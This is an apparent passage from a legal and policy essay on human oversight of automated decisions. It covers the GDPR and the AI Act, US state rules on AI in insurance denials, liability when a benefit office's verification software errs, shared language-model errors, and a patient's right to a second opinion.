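Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the two articles call for different kinds of human involvement. Involvement is constitutive, like a gate, if the process can't produce a decision without a person. It is corrective, like a switch, if the system decides by default but a person can stop or change the result. The wording of Article 22 suggests constitutive involvement, while Article 14 requires corrective involvement and a person prepared to intervene. A clerk who must click "approve" before each payment has constitutive involvement, but provides no oversight if the clerk never reads the file.

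If the benefit office holds a disputed award until a caseworker rules on it, the caseworker is a gate for that award. An award the systems agree on has no gate, and it has a switch only if someone can intervene before the money goes out. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on where the process begins and ends. A person always takes part in "settling disputes" but usually not in "deciding claims", so an office could describe the same arrangement as human or automated.

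They also count some less direct control as corrective. A manager can review last month's awards to improve later ones, or set the comparator's threshold before a claim arrives to limit what the software may do, but neither step means that a person has decided the baker's claim.

Baum and Laux base their account of Article 22 on its wording, and the SCHUFA ruling suggests that a perfunctory click of approval would not satisfy the court. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still be solely automated under the GDPR even when the provider and deployer have both met the AI Act's oversight requirements. The GDPR test is how far the software determined the outcome, so an office has to satisfy both laws.

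### Proving that oversight works

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A warning in the manual may not be enough, because many causes of the bias, such as heavy workloads and poor training, are under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures must actually work, and that deployers probably share the duty.

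Enforcing that duty would be difficult. One wrongly approved award doesn't prove automation bias, because the caseworker may have read the file carefully and still made a mistake. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions and some way of knowing the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions overseers received and how quickly they made each decision.

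A verifier's records would help such an expert. If the primary system was wrong in 254 of the 1,008 disagreements and caseworkers kept its answer in 98 per cent of them, they changed only about 20 decisions and left at least 234 errors in place. The office would need an independent review of the disputed files to know that 254 answers were wrong. Even then, caseworkers might have left the errors because of overwork or pressure from managers rather than automation bias.

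Regulators could also check oversight against a list of requirements, such as training for the overseer and a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that an ineffective arrangement could pass such a check. Experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors provide better evidence, but they are expensive and the results may not apply elsewhere. A relatively cheap experiment would be to plant fictional wrong decisions among the real ones that caseworkers review, as a regulator might do to test a verifier.

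Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers for responding to the weaknesses of algorithms by simply adding a person. They argue that the law should regulate the combination of people and software, because the two working together create problems of their own. For a benefit office, this would mean a requirement to employ caseworkers, along with rules about their workloads, the evidence they see and their power to suspend a decision.

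### Human review in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. California comes closest for private companies, with regulations that its privacy agency completed in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, they cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

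A second program doesn't meet that definition, so a lender that sent only disagreements to its staff would still be using automated decision-making for every other applicant. The regulations require notice and generally a chance to opt out. In many cases, a business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state benefit office.

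Some states have stricter rules for health insurers. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

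These laws focus on refusals, where patients have most to lose. If an insurer's primary system and a verifier both concluded that a scan was unnecessary, a doctor would still have to decide before the insurer could refuse it in California. If both concluded that it was necessary, the insurer could generally approve it automatically. A benefit office could voluntarily divide its decisions the same way, with a caseworker examining every refusal or cut, even when the systems agree. A person would then review some of the cases in which both systems make the same error, which the comparator can't reveal. The state laws on independent verification organisations don't require such a review.

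### Who answers when the check goes wrong

The benefit office made the award, so existing law requires the office to correct it. The baker can appeal for the missing €40 without proving whose software failed. The law is less clear about who must pay for further harm, such as an eviction, and how the office and its two suppliers should divide the cost.

If the verifier correctly calculates €340 but the caseworker overrides the warning and keeps the award at €300, the office can't blame the verifier. A court deciding on compensation would often ask whether the caseworker had been careless, and the warning would be evidence that the office knew of the problem. But three-quarters of the warnings in the earlier example are false, so overriding one is not careless in itself. A caseworker who never looked at the dates on the payslip would be in a much weaker position than the London arbitrators,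 who studied the mammograms and saw no sign of cancer. There is no settled rule on how much investigation a machine's warning requires. An office might avoid buying a verifier because its warnings could be used in court, unless the law also treated the lack of a check as evidence of carelessness.

If the verifier is wrong and the caseworker follows it, the office still has to correct the award. It may be able to recover its costs from the verifier's operator, depending on their contract. The operator would probably reply that it only reported a difference and the caseworker made the decision, much as SCHUFA argued that its lenders made the decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument under Article 22, but the ruling concerned data protection and doesn't settle who pays damages for a negligent calculation.

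When both systems make the same error, they agree, so the caseworker has no disagreement to resolve. The office might cite that agreement as proof that it took care, but this is convincing only if it had tested the two systems for shared errors and reviewed a sample of the cases on which they agreed. Each supplier could also blame the other, because if either system had been right, the two would have disagreed and a caseworker might have corrected the award. Even then, if caseworkers are right 90 per cent of the time, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of the same loss. If both suppliers had built their systems on one company's language model, that company might be partly responsible too.

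Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how a shared language model could affect promises of compensation. In the model, a firm promises to pay a client if its AI-based service fails, but the client collects only if the failure can be established. The probability of establishing it is:

θ₀ × (1 − ξκ)

Here θ₀ is the probability when the checker and the checked system share nothing, ξ is how far they rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the fraction of AI errors that are common to both. Suppose θ₀ is 80 per cent and half of the errors are shared. With separate models, a promised payment of €1,250 would cover a €1,000 loss on average, because the client would collect four times in five. With one shared model, the probability falls to 40 per cent and the promised payment would have to be €2,500. Courts in some countries won't enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. Bauer did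 not estimate these quantities from real disputes. The problem largely disappears when the verifier applies exact rules instead of a language model.

If the verifier doesn't respond and the office pays €300 without a check, the contract may entitle the office to compensation. The baker's legal position depends on why the office had a verifier. If the law that authorised automated decisions listed the check as a safeguard, going ahead without it could be unlawful. If the office had adopted the check voluntarily, it could argue that the baker was no worse off than before the office had a verifier. A court might still find the office careless for continuing when waiting would have done little harm. A hospital that can postpone a radiotherapy session until the second calculation arrives has less excuse for continuing than an office whose claimants need to pay their rent that day.

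EU lawmakers have left some of these questions open. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with the difficulty of proving claims about AI. Bauer reports no successor. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm in some circumstances, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

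That could help a patient who received the wrong dose of radiation because both calculation programs were defective. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the baker recover €40 or a late-payment fee. The GDPR allows compensation for financial harm, but only if somebody has broken it, and an incorrect award doesn't prove that. Otherwise, the baker would depend on national law, which varies by country.

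### A patient's right to a second opinion

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have the right to demand a second opinion when their diagnosis or treatment plan relies on AI. Either a doctor or another, independent AI system could provide it.

Unlike Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which binds the doctor, this right belongs to the patient, who could use it even if the doctor and the AI agreed. They prefer rights like this to relying on risk-based regulation such as the AI Act, under which a company's duties depend on how dangerous lawmakers consider a type of system. A misdiagnosed patient needs a remedy for that diagnosis, whatever the software's risk category.

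Allowing an AI to give the second opinion would make the right to one cheaper and more widely available, especially where specialists are scarce. But the two systems may make the same error, and a patient cannot test for this. A hospital would therefore have to offer a second system that had been tested for how often it makes the same errors as the first.

The second opinion may also leave the patient with two conflicting diagnoses and no way to choose between them. Each false alarm may cause anxiety and unnecessary tests. So the right would need to include access to a doctor when the systems disagree, which would reduce the savings. Jongsma and Sand's objection to Kempt and Nagel also applies here, because agreement between two systems that can't provide explanations doesn't give the patient a reason for the diagnosis.

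A right to a second opinion also protects only the patients who use it. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients, and a second system would expose 25 of those errors. If one patient in ten asks for a second opinion, and those who ask are no more likely than others to have been misdiagnosed, the check will expose only two or three errors. Patients with unusual symptoms may be more likely to ask, which would improve the result, but people who are very ill or unfamiliar with the health system may be less likely to. Automatic checking would cover every patient, and the right would still be useful to those with reason to doubt a diagnosis on which both systems agreed.
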